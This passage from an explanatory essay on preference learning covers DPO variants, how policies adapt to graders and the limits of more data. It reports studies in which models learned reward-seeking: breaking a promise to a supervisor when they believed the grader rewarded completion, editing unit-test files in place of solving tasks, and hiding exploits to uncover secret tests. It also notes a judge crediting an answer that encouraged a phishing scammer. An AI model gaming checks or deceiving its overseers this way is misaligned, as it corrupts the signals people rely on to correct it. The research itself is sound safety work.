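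Le and colleagues nevertheless report improvements. The win rates come from a larger language model that compared each policy's answers with the preferred answers in the dataset. β-DPO is a variant of DPO that adjusts the strength of the penalty during training.

| Dataset and policy | DPO | β-DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 56.5% | 56.6% | 56.8% |
| HH-RLHF, TinyLlama-1.1B | 54.7% | 56.3% | 56.8% |
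| HH-RLHF, Qwen2.5-3B | 58.2% | 59.9% | 57.5% |
| SHP, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 52.7% | 53.0% | 54.5% |
| SHP, TinyLlama-1.1B | 52.8% | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| SHP, Qwen2.5-3B | 55.0% | 53.7% | 55.5% |

CDPO came first in five of the six rows, though mostly by a point or two, and last in the other. The size of its lead depends on the judge. For the largest policy on SHP, CDPO beat DPO by 0.5 points according to one judge and by 14 according to another.

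CDPO also predicted held-out human choices better than DPO, by 1 to 6 points. All the accuracy figures are multiples of 1/256, which suggests a test set of only 256 pairs and a standard error of about 3 points for each figure. If the gain is real, it may come from training on several versions of each prompt rather than from removing confounding. A control with meaningless labels in place of u would test this.

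### Policies that adapt to the grader

The people who wrote the candidate biographies in Fong and Grimmer's experiment weren't trying to score well in it. Advertisers and politicians adapt their wording to its measured effects, but most writers in these studies didn't know about the measure. Training changes a policy so that it scores higher on the measure, and this can undo the relationship the measure relied on. If cautious answers used to be more accurate, a reward model may learn to reward phrases such as "I may be wrong". Once the policy adds the phrase to every answer, the phrase no longer helps predict which answers are accurate.

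A policy could also represent the grader, the process that scores its outputs, and act on what it believes the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to detect because a model that follows its developers' intentions behaves the same way whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended. The researchers therefore change the model's beliefs and observe whether its behaviour changes.

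They start with a harmless choice in programming, such as single or double quotation marks. They generate thousands of documents, including memos and news articles, that describe what the grader and another authority prefer, and train the model on them. The documents never show a model acting on these preferences. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers double quotes and users prefer single ones, and a second copy learns the reverse. The measure is

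gap = logit(share of double quotes in the first copy) − logit(share in the second), with logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p))

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the users'. Changing only the model's belief about the grader would not be enough, because a model that learned that the grader liked double quotes might conclude that users liked them too, and use them to please users. This happened in early experiments, so the researchers gave the grader and users conflicting preferences.

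They applied the method to four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the gap in favour of the grader grew during training, whether the grader was compared with users, OpenAI's leadership or fictional EU laws. The gaps among those three changed much less. If later checkpoints had simply absorbed the documents better, those gaps should have grown too.

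A second experiment replaced quotation marks with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by using it. The figures show how often it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

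In both conditions, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference to the grader's. The late checkpoint was therefore honest mainly when it believed honesty would earn reward.

This is strong evidence about that run, because the researchers changed the beliefs and compared the same model under both. But it is a single run, the tests were mostly short programming tasks, and the trend was weaker or uncertain on two of the four main coding tests. The documents described an automatic code grader, so the results may not carry over to a reward model trained on human preferences.

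When a policy adapts to the estimate, it threatens consistency, the assumption that a treatment means the same thing each time. An honest answer from a model that values honesty may look identical in the preference data to one from a model that expects a reward for it, but the two models may behave differently when the grader changes or is absent.

### What raters choose and what benefits them

Even a perfect causal estimate of raters' choices may not measure which response helps them more. Suppose that in a randomised comparison, 70% of students choose a full solution to a homework problem over a set of hints, but students who receive the hints do better in an exam a month later. The 70% estimate is unbiased, but a reward model trained on it would still train the policy to give the less useful answer. Better adjustment for confounders can't fix this, because the data don't include the exam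 results.

Raters' choices are still informative when they correlate with benefit. Suppose preference scores and benefit are normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.5 across a policy's existing answers. Choosing the answer with the highest preference score out of 64 would raise that score by about 2.3 standard deviations and the benefit by about 1.2. But the correlation describes only the existing answers, and training can increase whatever raters like without increasing the benefit, just as it increased length without improving accuracy.

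The choice of outcome can make even an evaluation misleading, as an example from Le and colleagues shows. In a prompt from HH-RLHF, a user planning a phishing scam asks whether password-cracking software is easy to use. The dataset includes such prompts so that models can learn not to help. CDPO's answer encouraged the user, but the judge counted it as a win over the dataset's preferred answer because it was instructed to pick the more helpful response.

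A developer who wants to know what benefits people has to measure something closer to benefit, such as exam results or whether a repair worked. Randomisation and adjustment then apply as before, with a different Y. These outcomes take longer to collect, and one result may follow a whole conversation, which makes it harder to tell which answer caused it.

### The case for simpler remedies

Many developers would say they don't need causal methods if they can collect more comparisons, keep labelling the policy's latest answers, or check answers automatically.

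Aouad and colleagues provide the best evidence on the first of these. They prove that no policy can improve the average true reward by more than

σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

Here M is the number of comparisons, K is the allowed divergence, σ is the standard deviation of the true reward across responses, and p is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. More data therefore justify a larger divergence, but only in proportion to the logarithm of M. If p is 1, increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, raises the ceiling by 37%, from 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

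Their experiments showed similarly slow growth. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the "true" preferences, and models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from 600 to 300,000 of its choices. The researchers then used each small model to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest model, a curve based on the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak true reward, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%. The growth was just as slow when noise reversed a third of the labels.

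The conditions made it easier for more data to help, because the labels had no systematic bias. If raters had given undeserved credit for length, 300,000 comparisons would have measured that credit more precisely. The researchers also used the true reward to find each peak, but a developer can't observe it. More data of the same kind would still leave correlated features correlated, as in the robotics study described earlier.

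Relabelling as training proceeds is more promising in principle. In the length example, the developer could pause training when answers reached 400 words and ask raters to compare them with shorter ones. Raters who cared only about correctness would show no preference for the longer answers, and retraining on their labels could remove the reward model's bonus for length before the policy reached 2,300 words. The new labels apply to texts the policy now writes, so no large weights are necessary. This deals with extrapolation, but not with raters who prefer flattery or a policy whose answers always combine the same features. Aouad and colleagues assume the developer chooses the comparisons in advance, and they leave adaptive collection to future work.

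Automatic checks, already common in training on mathematics and code, replace the rater with a program. If the program awards 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the policy gets no bonus for length and has no rater to mislead. When the check is sound, a causal analysis of raters' preferences adds little.

But a policy can also exploit gaps in a check. Højmark and colleagues examined two models that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks with unit tests, small programs that check whether code works. Both models learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems. Training of this kind raised the average shift towards the grader's preference in one coding choice from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Højmark and colleagues also cite a June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an organisation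 that tests AI models. The model hid exploits in intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests, and METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup.

A developer can repair a faulty test by stopping the model from editing it, which is usually easier than finding out why raters preferred one essay to another. But many requests have no test like the ones that check whether code runs. The developer still depends on human judgement to decide, for example, whether a reply to someone who has just lost a job is kind and sensible.
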